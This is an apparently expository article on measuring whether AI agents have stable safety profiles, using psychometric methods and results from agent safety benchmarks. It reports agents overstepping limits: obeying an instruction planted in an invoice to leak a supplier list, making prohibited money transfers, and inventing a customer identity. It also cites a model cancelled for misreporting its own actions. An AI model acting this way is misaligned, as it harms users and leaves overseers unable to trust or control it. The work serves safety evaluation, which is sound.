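# Do language model agents have stable safety profiles? Psychometric methods and evidence

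## What it means to say an agent has a safety profile

A safety profile is the pattern of an AI agent's rule-breaking across the conditions that can set it off. The idea comes from psychological testing, where a profile is a person's set of scores on several scales instead of one total. Anyone who speaks of an agent's profile assumes that the pattern belongs to the agent and would recur with other prompts, tasks and software. That assumption may be false, and the methods for checking it come mostly from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures things nobody can observe directly. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's release in September 2026, after it had done worse than its predecessor in two internal evaluations, one of keeping to its authorised scope and one of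 reporting its own actions. How much weight such results deserve in a release decision depends on whether they would hold beyond the tests that produced them.

### Agents, violations and causes

Suppose a company uses an AI system to pay its suppliers. The system reads emailed invoices, checks each one against a ledger and sends the money. One invoice includes a line in small print telling whoever processes it to email the full supplier list to an outside address. The company's rules forbid this, but the system sends the list anyway, then pays the invoice.

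The system is an agent: a language model together with a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and control loop. Emailing the list is a violation, meaning an action in a test episode that breaks a stated safety rule or causes a defined harm. The cause is the condition that set off the violation, here an instruction that somebody planted in the material the agent was reading. Other causes could have led the same agent to the same act. The user might have told it to leak the list, which is a harmful request. Or the pressure might have come from the task itself, if the agent had a deadline and found that sending the list outside was the quickest way to get a missing figure confirmed.

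Testers have good reason to treat the model and its scaffold as one system. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, with and without tools, under identical prompts and policies. Without tools, the model never gave advice that broke the policy. With tools that could move money, it attempted or completed prohibited transfers in 63% of baseline scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones. The two results measure different things, because a model without tools cannot transfer anything, so the model's clean record in conversation did not predict how the agent would behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that this problem applies to agents generally, because they receive different inputs than chat models do, are more capable, and act over many steps, while a questionnaire takes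 only one.

### Level and shape

The violation rates in this table are invented. Each is the percentage of test episodes in which an agent committed a violation, and the figure in brackets gives the profile shape.

| Agent | Planted instruction | Harmful request | Task pressure | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 (+10) | 5 (−5) | 10 (−5) | 15 |
| B | 10 (−10) | 15 (+5) | 20 (+5) | 15 |
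| C | 35 (0) | 25 (0) | 30 (0) | 30 |
| Average | 25 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

Agents A and B have the same overall level, 15%, so they would tie on a leaderboard. But A breaks rules mainly when it reads planted instructions, while B does so mainly in the other two conditions. A company that lets strangers email its agent faces three times the risk with A as with B.

For each cause, an agent's shape is its rate for that cause, minus the agent's own average, minus the average for that cause across all agents, plus the grand average. For A and planted instructions, this gives 30 − 15 − 25 + 20 = +10. Agent C's values are all zero because its three rates differ only as the averages for the three causes differ, leaving C 10 points worse than average on each. A single number therefore describes C well enough, but it would describe A and B badly.

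An agent's shape in this sense depends on which other agents are in the table, because changing them changes the averages. It also depends on the scale. C's figures would differ slightly from zero in log-odds, which many statistical models use instead of percentages. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), a conceptual paper without data, argues that AI evaluation has mostly produced rankings where it needs profiles, because a model can beat another on the total and still be more suggestible. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes that the shape is real, and a profile needs more evidence to support it than a ranking does.

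### Tendencies, abilities and what a score measures

Testers don't observe suggestibility directly, but infer it as a quantity that would explain why an agent acts safely in some episodes and not in others. Psychologists call what they intend to measure a construct. A latent trait is a construct treated as an unobserved quantity that is higher in some agents than in others and that testers infer from many responses. A score is reliable to the extent that repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it reflects the intended construct and not something else.

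A test can be perfectly reliable and still invalid. For example, if a test hides instructions in attachments, an agent that cannot open attachments will score zero violations on every run, whether or not it would resist manipulation.

Capability, what an agent can do, can be confused with propensity, what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that the two also affect success differently. More capability only helps, whereas a propensity can do harm if it is too strong or too weak. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. A reckless agent chooses the $500 gamble and a timid one takes the $10, but the $30 gamble is worth most on average. They therefore model success as likely when a propensity falls within a certain range and unlikely when it falls above or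 below that range.

They then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other of four propensities, including risk aversion. The propensities they estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The experiment is good evidence that the method can detect a tendency when one is present. But the researchers had induced these tendencies, and the language models were answering multiple-choice questions, so the experiment does not show whether agents have stable tendencies of their own.

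An agent can avoid violations by doing nothing, so *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), a benchmark that scores the tool calls agents execute in simulated economic settings, reports the rate of inaction separately and treats it as abstention, not safety. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests office-work agents in simulated workspaces. Without added skills or prompting, all but one of its combinations of model and scaffold had violation rates between 0 and 2.3%. The exception was GPT-5.4 in the Codex scaffold, at 5.5%, which the paper explains by saying that Codex by itself encourages enough activity for safety-relevant actions to arise. If so, the other rates were low partly because the agents did not get far enough to do damage.

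### Three explanations of one pattern

If Agent A's row appeared in real data, it might reflect a trait, meaning that A is more prone than other agents to follow planted instructions, including in scenarios nobody has written yet.

It may instead come from the wording. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) put 12 agents through 1,072 scenarios in two versions, one of them with an explicit safety warning. Unsafe behaviour occurred in 47.1% of cases overall, and the warning lowered the rate for most kinds of risk. If a warning took ten points off every agent's rates, it would lower the level of their profiles but leave the shapes unchanged. Wording is a bigger problem when it affects agents unequally, as happened in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). One scaffold in that study split each question into parts, which removed the multiple-choice options from most of what the model saw. On a test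 of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), this scaffold lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, although the underlying items were the same. The test used benchmark questions rather than actions in an environment, but it shows that a comparison between two models can depend heavily on the format used.

Alternatively, the choice of tasks may be responsible. If all the planted-instruction scenarios involved email and all the harmful requests involved code, the first column of the table would measure how agents handle email as much as how they handle planted instructions. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which modelled how agents slide into violations step by step, found this more common in communication and data-handling tasks than in technical ones, with preliminary evidence across models that the structure of the task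 mattered more than the particular model. If all agents do worse on email, subtracting the column average removes the problem. But if A is unusually careless with email, the +10 remains after the subtraction, and the tester will mistake a stable weakness with email for one with planted instructions.

All three explanations can be partly true of the same number. We can't separate them by studying one table. We need to test every agent on the same wordings and tasks, with several of each for every cause.

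### The same dispute about people

Psychologists argued for decades over whether people behave consistently from one situation to the next. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) recounts that early trait theorists assumed they do, but that from 1968 Walter Mischel and others showed that stable traits alone do not explain behaviour across diverse situations. The situationist movement that followed became prominent in the late 1960s and 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*. Its supporters pointed to experiments in which trivial circumstances changed moral conduct. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites two, in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Critics of situationism either attacked the experiments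 or revised the idea of a character trait to allow for such sensitivity.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that a person's stable characteristics are a set of if–then patterns (*Towards Human-Like Interaction*, 2026). For example, two people may lose their tempers equally often, but one does so when criticised and the other when queuing, and both patterns may persist for years. Gordon Allport had allowed for something similar in 1937. According to *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), he held that one tendency can show itself in quite different acts if they serve the same function. Counting violations can therefore mislead, because leaking a file and deleting one may or may not express the same weakness.

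*Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes the compromise as an equation in which behaviour equals a stable level, plus a response to the situation, plus noise, with a further term for responses peculiar to the person. In the invented table, the stable level corresponds closely to the last column, the shared response to the situation to the bottom row, and the personal term to the figure in brackets. The paper also notes that most variation in people's trait-related behaviour occurs within the same person, from one moment to the next. So large swings between causes do not count against an agent's having a profile unless they fail to repeat.

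The analogy with people is limited because an engineer can put the same model into a new scaffold in an afternoon, while a person cannot replace their memory and habits that quickly. A safety profile's stability across scaffolds is therefore separate from its stability across situations.

### Five testable claims

The statement "This agent has a stable safety profile" is too vague to test as it stands. It combines five claims, some of which can be true of an agent while others are false.

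1. The pattern recurs on reruns. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one scenario can end differently on different days. If each rate in the table came from 20 episodes, A's 30% would be six violations and B's 10% would be two, a gap that chance can easily produce.

2. It survives rewording. Changes that leave the rule, the temptation and the available actions alone should leave the pattern alone too. Chat models give grounds for doubt. When Shaw and colleagues put a short, unpleasant and irrelevant story before clear-cut moral choices, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, became about 30 percentage points less likely on average to pick the option that followed the moral rule.

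3. It survives new tasks and new scaffolds. A weakness for planted instructions should appear in calendars and code repositories as well as in invoices, and should not vanish when the control loop changes.

4. Its scores mean the same across groups. Suppose one developer trains its agents on scenarios that resemble the test. Their low scores would then reflect familiarity, and an agent from another developer with the same score would in fact be the safer one. Psychometricians call the property that rules this out measurement invariance.

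5. It predicts behaviour outside the test, in episodes that played no part in estimating the profile and preferably in real use.

Evidence on some of this comes from agents performing tasks, though it concerns their style and not their safety. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) define traits as "tendencies that recur across tasks and distinguish one agent from another". They looked for traits in 27,803 recorded runs by 80 models in 50 scaffolds, starting with 318 features of what agents did and how they wrote. They kept a feature only if its averages were similar in two random halves of the runs, it ranked the models similarly from task to task, and it differed enough between models. Only 79 features passed, and they reduced these to six dimensions, such as how much an agent plans.

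So some behaviour does follow the model from task to task, but the thresholds were low. The average correlation between tasks had to be only 0.3, and differences between models had to account for only a tenth of the variation left after adjusting for task and scaffold. That adjustment removed each scaffold's average effect, but none of the three filters tested whether a model keeps its tendencies when it moves to another scaffold. Three quarters of the candidate features failed even with these low thresholds and no such test, so we can't assume that violations, which are rarer than planning, will do better.

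Each of the five claims has to hold separately for level and for shape, and shape is harder to establish. Each rate comes from 20 episodes, so A's 30% for planted instructions has a standard error (the typical size of a random miss) of about 10 percentage points, as large as the +10 that was supposed to distinguish A. A's overall level pools 60 episodes and has a standard error of about 4 points. A tester could therefore be fairly sure that C is worse than A but have little idea whether A and B differ in shape.

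## Recording violations by cause

A test episode produces a long log of messages, tool calls and replies from the environment. To compare agents, testers must reduce each log to one entry in a table, and how they do this can change the agent's measured safety profile.

### From episodes to a response matrix

The table is a response matrix. Each row is an agent (a model with its scaffold), each column is an item (one scored test scenario), and each entry records how that agent did on that item. In *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, an entry can be binary, a fraction between 0 and 1, or missing.

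In this invented example, 1 means a violation and 0 means none.

| Agent | Planted: invoice | Planted: calendar | Request: leak list | Request: delete logs | Pressure: deadline | Pressure: broken tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | missing |

Each column is labeled with a cause. Averaging A's entries for each cause gives violation rates of 100% for planted instructions, 0% for harmful requests and 50% for task pressure.

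Testers often run each scenario several times. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents harmless requests that are risky to carry out, uses five attempts per task. If the entry is the fraction of runs with a violation, two violations in five runs gives 0.4. A tester could instead enter 1 if any of the five runs had a violation, since a single violation may do serious damage, but an agent that commits a violation in 10% of runs would then score 0.41 on average. All entries in a matrix should therefore use the same scoring method and the same number of runs.

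Missing entries in the matrix can also make agents hard to compare. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark whose matrix is 88.8% full because older models were tested only on the earlier problems. If only newer agents face the newest attacks, their row averages aren't directly comparable with those of older agents, because the two groups took partly different tests.

### Building the cause in or inferring it afterwards

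Testers can build the cause of a violation into the scenario. For example, they can hide an instruction in an invoice and keep everything else harmless, so they know which column any violation belongs in before an agent runs. Alternatively, they can let agents work, collect the violations, and have a person or a language model read each log and decide what caused the violation.

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) adapted tasks from existing benchmarks to build in pressure as a cause of violations, then compared agents under low and high pressure. In one task, the user had to reach Tokyo by 09:00, the rules forbade flying, and the fastest train arrived five hours late. For GPT-4o, an older model, the average share of safety constraints satisfied fell from 71.1% under low pressure to 54.5% under high pressure, while its rate of achieving the goal rose from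 60.9% to 69.0%. The agent failed 28.9% of the safety checks under low pressure, so high pressure accounts for only about 17 of the 45.5 percentage points it failed under high pressure. A built-in label records the condition the tester set, and testers need a matched control to find out how many of the violations that condition caused.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* used both methods. The researchers wrote or generated 67 scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk and gave every agent the same set. They then coded a primary cause for each of 170 unsafe episodes. They attributed 48 to weak reasoning about authority, 40 to an attacker's pressure, 29 to misreading the context, 26 to poor reasoning about consequences, and the rest to other causes. These counts help an engineer decide what to fix, but they can't be used to compare agents, and the researchers warn that they are not failure rates. Llama 3.3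 70B supplied 50 of the episodes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only two. Claude was among the safest agents in the study, but weak reasoning about authority caused one of its two episodes (50%) and 18 of Llama's 50 (36%), so comparing those percentages would make Claude seem to have the bigger problem with authority.

The coded episodes do not record exposure, the number of chances an agent had to commit a violation from a given cause. Suppose an agent meets 80 planted instructions and obeys 8, then receives 20 harmful requests and carries out 4. A log of its violations contains twice as many from planted instructions as from harmful requests. But the rates are 10% and 20%, so harmful requests are the greater weakness. Readers can't calculate these rates from the log alone, because it omits the cases where the agent did not comply.

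A judge could also read the safe episodes and count how often each agent was exposed to each cause. That would help, but agents choose their own path through a task, so two agents given the same task can have different exposures for reasons that may be unrelated to safety. A tester can give every agent the same exposures only by assigning the causes in advance.

Even then, the tester has to keep the cause fixed during the episode. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, GPT-5.4 played the attacker and adapted each message to what the agent had done so far, so an agent that resisted at first faced different pressure from one that gave in. This is more realistic than a fixed script, but it makes the comparison between agents less fair.

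Judges also make mistakes about causes. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could identify the source of the risk from finished logs of unsafe episodes. GPT-5.4 chose the correct source from eight options 33.6% of the time. The best judge, a small model trained for the task, was right 46.8% of the time, while three human annotators averaged 84.7% on a sample of 50 logs.

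Accuracy also varied by cause. GPT-5.4 was right in 73.8% of cases where a malicious user was the source, but almost never where the tool itself was malicious. When someone had tampered with a tool's description, most judges attributed the violation to a more familiar cause, such as the user's input. A profile built from such labels would overstate agents' weakness to harmful requests and understate their weakness to compromised tools, so even an agent equally prone to both would appear to have an uneven profile.

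### Separating cause, behaviour and harm

Testers who build causes in still have to decide what counts as one. Li and colleagues classify each unsafe episode on three axes, which *AgentDoG* (2026), a model for monitoring agents that uses the same taxonomy, describes as where the risk comes from, how it shows in the agent's behaviour and what harm follows. An annotator would classify the invoice agent's leak of the supplier list like this:

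| Axis | Categories in ATBench | The supplier-list episode |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 8 | Instruction hidden in content the agent reads |
| Failure mode | 14 | Unauthorised disclosure of information |
| Real-world harm | 10 | Loss of privacy and confidentiality |

Only the risk source corresponds to a cause. Its eight categories are malicious requests from the user, instructions embedded in an otherwise harmless prompt, instructions hidden in outside content, false or unreliable information, tampered tool descriptions, malicious tools, corrupted tool results, and the agent's own faulty reasoning. None covers a deadline or an incentive in the task. An annotator would probably have to label a violation that occurred under time pressure as faulty reasoning, so a tester who wants to record task pressure as a cause would need to add a category for it.

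*AgentDoG* criticises earlier schemes for listing prompt injection (a planted instruction) beside unauthorised access, as if they were the same kind of thing. An episode can easily be both. Suppose an agent commits ten violations, and in each a planted instruction led it to open files it had no right to see. One judge might file all ten under injection, while another files five under each heading. The second judge's table would show two moderate weaknesses where the agent has one, and a fix for planted instructions would appear to cure both. Keeping the categories separate is hard even for people who set out to do it. *AgentDoG* describes unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction and as a behaviour a page later.

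Even labels built into the episodes can be wrong. Li and colleagues generated their episodes from the taxonomy, so each unsafe one had an intended risk source. Five reviewers audited the whole set and changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict in only 5 of 1,000 episodes, but they corrected the risk source in 64 of about 500 unsafe ones. Each episode also has only one primary label per axis, so any second cause goes unrecorded.

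Categories go out of date as well. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the three axes but changes the categories within them for two newer kinds of agent. For OpenClaw, which works across many applications, it adds risks such as contaminated session memory, and for the coding agent Codex it adds instructions planted in a repository's files. It also defines some older categories more precisely. A profile needs the same categories for every agent, so testers can compare the two kinds of agent only on categories whose definitions stayed the same.

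Other well-known schemes don't classify violations by cause. *AGENT-SAFETYBENCH* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists ten failure modes that describe how agents go wrong, such as calling a tool before gathering the necessary information, trusting a tool's results without checking them, or failing to call a tool that was needed. The researchers assigned the expected modes to each of their 2,000 test cases, so all 16 agents, built on models of that period, faced the same cases. But some cases have several modes, so one violation lowers several scores at once. Those scores will tend to rise and fall together even if the underlying weaknesses are unrelated.

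*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts violations by the rule the agent broke. The customer-service agents could break a rule by acting before verifying a customer's identity, acting without the customer's explicit confirmation, or using made-up data. In one episode, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, which the simulated shop accepted. The episode counts as made-up data, but that label doesn't show whether the customer's reluctance caused the violation or the agent would have invented an identity anyway.

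The causes that *ForesightSafety-SAGE* coded in its 170 episodes belong to different axes. Attacker pressure is a source of risk, while weak reasoning about authority is a diagnosis of how the agent failed. If an attacker pushes an agent into approving a payment it has no authority to approve, both labels fit, so the split between 48 and 40 depends partly on how the coders labeled such cases.

### Why shares create false trade-offs

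Reports often give the share of violations due to each cause, for example that two thirds of an agent's violations came from planted instructions. These shares must add up to 100%, so when one falls, at least one other must rise.

With 20 episodes per cause, Agent A's original rates of 30%, 5% and 10% correspond to 6, 1 and 2 violations. Suppose its developer releases a version that commits only 2 violations in the planted-instruction episodes and behaves as before in the rest.

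| | Planted instruction | Harmful request | Task pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, rate | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| New version, rate | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Old version, share of violations | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| New version, share of violations | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The update did not change the rate at which harmful requests or task pressure led the agent to commit violations, even though each cause's share of all violations almost doubled.

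The same arithmetic distorts comparisons across many agents. If three shares s₁, s₂ and s₃ add up to 1 for every agent, then

Cov(s₁, s₂) + Cov(s₁, s₃) = −Var(s₁),

so at least one of the two covariances must be negative if s₁ varies at all. With k causes whose shares vary equally, the average correlation between them is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three causes. An analyst could easily take this for a discovery that agents which resist one kind of attack are weak against another. Shares also hide the level, since an agent with a tenth of A's violations under every cause would have exactly the same shares.

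The remedy is to divide the violations from each cause by the number of exposures to that cause. These rates need not add up to 100%. Sah and colleagues report that GLM-4-9B, a small open model, broke the identity rule in 42.4% of airline episodes, the confirmation rule in 20.7% and the rule against made-up data in 68.9%. The total is 132% because one episode can break several rules. The same paper also mixes up the two measures. In its retail tasks, another small model, GPT-OSS-20B, used made-up data in 93.7% of episodes and broke neither of the other rules. The paper later gives 93.7% as the proportion of unsafe successes that involved made-up data, but that proportion should be 100% because there were no other types of violation.

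### Episodes that end early, stall or break

An episode can contain more than one possible cause of a violation. Suppose each of 20 episodes has a planted instruction near the start and a tight deadline near the end, and the test stops at the first violation. Agent E obeys the planted instruction in 12 episodes, reaches the deadline in the other 8 and breaks a rule there in 4. Agent F obeys the instruction in 2, reaches the deadline in 18 and breaks a rule there in 9. Both agents break a rule in half the episodes where they reach the deadline. Dividing the deadline violations by all 20 episodes instead gives 20% for E and 45% for F. E then looks more resistant to pressure only because most of its episodes ended before the deadline, when it obeyed the planted instruction.

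The simplest solution is to put one cause in each episode. If an episode has several causes, testers should record those the agent never reached as missing, not as safe. This still leaves some uncertainty, because the 8 runs in which E did not follow the planted instruction may not be typical of E.

Limits on episode length have a similar effect. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* stopped its main episodes after four turns. When the researchers reran 180 scenarios with a limit of ten, the unsafe rate rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, and for scenarios about errors that build up over many steps it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. A short limit therefore undercounts violations from some causes more than others. Sah and colleagues allowed one model 15 turns and the other 30, so their violation rates reflect unequal opportunities to commit violations as well as different behaviour.

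A low violation rate can also come from incompetence. Suppose two agents each receive 20 harmful requests. One attempts all 20 but completes only 5, while the other refuses 15 and completes 5. Both score 25% on a test that counts only completed harm, although the first would be far more dangerous with a better model or better tools. If the rules forbid attempts, the rates are 100% and 25%. Testers should therefore record attempts separately from completed harm.

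They should also distinguish the ways an agent can be safe. *BARC-Bench* separates finishing the task safely from deferring (stopping to ask the user) and counts both as passes. An agent that stalls does neither. Zhang and colleagues marked which of their tasks an agent could complete safely, because refusing is unhelpful in those tasks but right in the rest. Many tests don't collect this kind of information. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 24 of 40 behavioural benchmarks score only safety. Inactivity doesn't always explain low violation rates. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, agents with fewer unsafe episodes tended to make more progress on their tasks.

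Some episodes produce no usable result. If an agent commits 4 violations in 20 episodes and 6 others crash or end in unreadable output, its rate could be:

- 20%, if the tester counts the 6 as safe;
- 29%, if the tester drops them;
- 50%, if all 6 would have been violations.

The right choice depends on why the episodes failed. If the tester's own server crashed, the tester should run the episode again. If the agent produced malformed output, the failure should have its own code, because the agent would fail the same way in use, and the tester should publish the range from 20% to 50%. Testers therefore need to know what caused each failure. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday office tasks, found 940 attempts that failed every criterion and inferred that the agent had delivered nothing, but its released totals can't show whether the agent, the scaffold or the infrastructure was to blame.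 Dropping whole systems avoids the problem but biases the sample, as when *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) excluded one model from an analysis because 21% of its output was unreadable.

### Judge errors and copied scenarios

Suppose a judge catches 80% of real violations and wrongly flags 10% of safe episodes. If the true rate is p, the judge reports a rate of 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.7p. Agent A's true rates of 30%, 5% and 10% would be reported as 31%, 13.5% and 17%. Every difference between causes shrinks by 30%, so an imperfect judge makes the profile look flatter even when it is equally accurate for every cause. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true rate with p = (reported rate − 0.1) / 0.7.

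People have to label a sample of episodes to measure the error rates, which can be high. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged only 75.5% of 200 records correctly, while a small model they trained on 4,000 human labels reached 91.5%. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, human labels matched the main judge's in 78.1% of comparisons, but two people labelling the same episode agreed only 80.0% of the time, so much of the disagreement comes from episodes that are unclear. That audit covered 160 episodes, an average of ten for each kind of risk, which is too few to estimate error rates for each kind.

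Recording a separate rate for each cause matters because judges can agree overall and still disagree about particular causes. The study's four judges mostly agreed with one another on more than 85% of episodes. But its main judge, GPT-5.4, ranked resistance to correction and poor audit trails among the less frequent of the 16 kinds of failure, while another judge ranked them as the two most frequent, at about 85% each. Fixed rules don't remove the problem, since the study's automatic count of calls to forbidden tools was usually higher than the judges' rates for scenarios about misdirected goals and lower for those about human supervision. A tester who changes the judge or the rule between agents can mistake the resulting difference for a difference in the shape of the agents' safety profiles.

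Scenarios built from the same templates or examples make the evidence look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues made 200 of their test cases by combining 50 harmful questions with 20 templates for tricking a model. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, experts wrote seven scenarios for each kind of risk, and a language model expanded them into 60 more. If 20 scenarios are split evenly between two templates, and an agent always resists one trick and always falls for the other, its violation rate is 50%. Treating the scenarios as independent gives a standard error of 11 percentage points, but the tester has observed only two tricks, which gives a standard error of about 35 points.

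### The minimum record for each episode

Testers should store one line per episode and calculate the matrix from those lines, because nobody can recover the episodes from an average. Each line needs at least these eight fields.

| Field | Example | Why testers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name and release date | Updates can change behaviour under the same name |
| Scaffold | Name, version, tools and turn limit | It is part of the agent and affects exposure |
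| Prompt wording | Version 3, no safety warning | Wording can raise or lower violation rates |
| Scenario template | Invoice template 12, variant 4 | Variants of one template are not independent |
| Cause | Planted instruction; agent opened the file | Separates what the tester planted from what the agent met |
| Run number | 2 of 5 | Separates chance from differences between scenarios |
| Judge | Judge model and version, or name of the rule | Error rates differ between judges |
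| Outcome | Safe completion, refusal or deferral, attempted violation, completed violation, stall, or technical fault | Keeps incompetence and crashes from counting as safety |

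## Separating the agent from the prompt, the task and the scaffold

Testers who record each episode separately can work out how much of the variation in violation rates comes from the agents and how much from the wordings, tasks and scaffolds used in the test. The standard method is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. It estimates whether agents would keep their relative positions if another tester chose different wordings and tasks of the same kind.

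### Splitting the variation

Suppose every agent attempts every task in every wording. This is a crossed design, and it lets the tester write each score as a sum:

score = grand average + agent + task + wording + agent×task + agent×wording + task×wording + remainder

The agent term is the difference between one agent's average and the average of all agents. The agent×task term is what remains of an agent's result on a task after accounting for the agent's average performance and the task's overall difficulty. The residual term mixes higher-order interactions among the factors with chance, and a tester can separate the two only by running each combination of factors more than once. The variance of each term is called its variance component.

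A task that makes every agent worse by the same amount doesn't change their order, so the task and wording terms drop out of any comparison between agents. The interactions with the agent stay in, because they favour some agents over others. The generalizability coefficient, G, compares the variance that belongs to the agents with the variance that could upset their order:

G = σ²(agent) / [σ²(agent) + σ²(agent×task)/t + σ²(agent×wording)/w + σ²(remainder)/(t·w)]

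Here t is the number of tasks and w the number of wordings. Averaging over more tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t. Once testers have estimated the components, they can put in other values of t and w to project the coefficient for a test they haven't run. Psychometricians call this a decision study. This table uses invented components of 60 for agents, 60 for agent×task, 30 for agent×wording and 90 for the remainder.

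| Tasks | Wordings | Error variance | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 180 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 45 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 30 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 3 | 19 | 0.76 |

Ten tasks in three wordings measure an agent better than any number of tasks in one wording, because adding tasks does not average out the agent's reaction to that wording.

Reruns have the same limitation. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulates three language models rating 120 pieces of writing, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Reruns of a single model and wording agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a standard index. But G for a single run was only 0.74 when differences between models and wordings counted as error. Using five runs raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures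 illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about real models.

The tester also has to decide which conditions are samples from a larger set. Wordings and tasks usually are, since a claim about an agent should cover ones that nobody has tried. But a profile describes how an agent responds to particular named causes, so the tester treats causes as fixed and doesn't generalize to others.

G is the right coefficient for comparing agents. If a company instead wants to know whether an agent's violation rate is below 5%, the difficulty of the chosen tasks matters too. A second coefficient, dependability, therefore adds the task and wording terms to the error. In Kishore's example, dependability was 0.67 for one model, one wording and one run.

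### What a claim about shape needs

The coefficient above concerns an agent's level. A claim about shape rests on the agent×cause component, the variance of the agents' true shape values. Its coefficient has the same form:

G(shape) = σ²(agent×cause) / [σ²(agent×cause) + σ²(agent×task within cause)/t + σ²(reruns)/(t·r)]

Now t is the number of task sets for each cause, and r is the number of runs of each.

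In many tests the tasks are nested in causes, meaning that each task appears under only one cause, as when all the planted instructions arrive by email. With one task set per cause, the first two components can't be estimated separately. An agent that is careless with email will then appear to be weak against planted instructions, and adding another 200 email scenarios will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Each cause therefore needs several task sets.

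It is better still to cross tasks with causes by writing one version of each task for each cause. If an agent is careless with email, all its email rates then rise by a similar amount, which leaves the shape of its profile about the same. The only task-related error left is the three-way interaction between agent, task and cause, for example when an agent is weak against planted instructions in email but not elsewhere.

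### Eight models and three sources of pressure

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* uses this kind of design. Its 828 cases test whether agents follow rules such as a minimum wage or a limit on risky investments under pressure from three sources. In the first condition, the agent has a performance target and nobody asks it to break the rule. In the second, the user asks it to. In the third, the user's request is legitimate, but someone else in the scenario, such as a manager or client, pushes for the violation. The researchers ran eight models in the same scaffold, with three random seeds each. The models range from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 from 2026. The entries are violation rates in percent.

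| Model | Own target | User's request | Third party | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.9 | 32.7 | 22.7 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 | 30.9 | 26.9 | 23.9 |
| o3-mini | 18.0 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.0 | 30.4 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 17.3 | 32.6 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| GLM-5 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 43.1 | 48.1 | 40.2 |
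| Average | 17.6 | 27.9 | 24.8 | 23.4 |

The paper doesn't split the variance, but its rates are enough to do so.

1. For the models, take each model's average minus 23.4, square it, add up the eight squares and multiply by 3, since each average covers three sources. The result is 2,109.4.
2. For the sources, do the same with the three averages in the bottom row and multiply by 8. The result is 442.5.
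3. For the interaction, work out the shape value of each of the 24 rates, square them and add them up. For GLM-5 with its own target, the value is 10.1 − 8.5 − 17.6 + 23.4 = 7.4. The result is 341.7.

These add up to 2,893.6. Models account for 72.9% of the total, sources for 15.3% and the interaction for 11.8%, so most of the variation is in the models' overall levels.

Variation between seeds is too small to explain the interaction. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons it contains (7 for models and 14 for the interaction), gives mean squares of 301.3 and 24.4. The paper reports how much each rate varied between seeds, and the average variance is 1.1. Since each rate is an average over three seeds, this variation should contribute about 0.4 to the interaction's mean square. The observed figure is more than 60 times larger. After subtracting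 the seed variation, the typical shape value is about 5 percentage points, roughly half the typical difference in level.

A floor effect could also produce an interaction. If a pressure multiplied every model's odds of a violation by the same factor, the violation rates of models that rarely break rules would change by fewer percentage points than those of less safe models. Converting the rates to log-odds removes this problem. The shares become 79.2% for models, 10.5% for sources and 10.3% for the interaction, so the interaction shrinks slightly but does not disappear.

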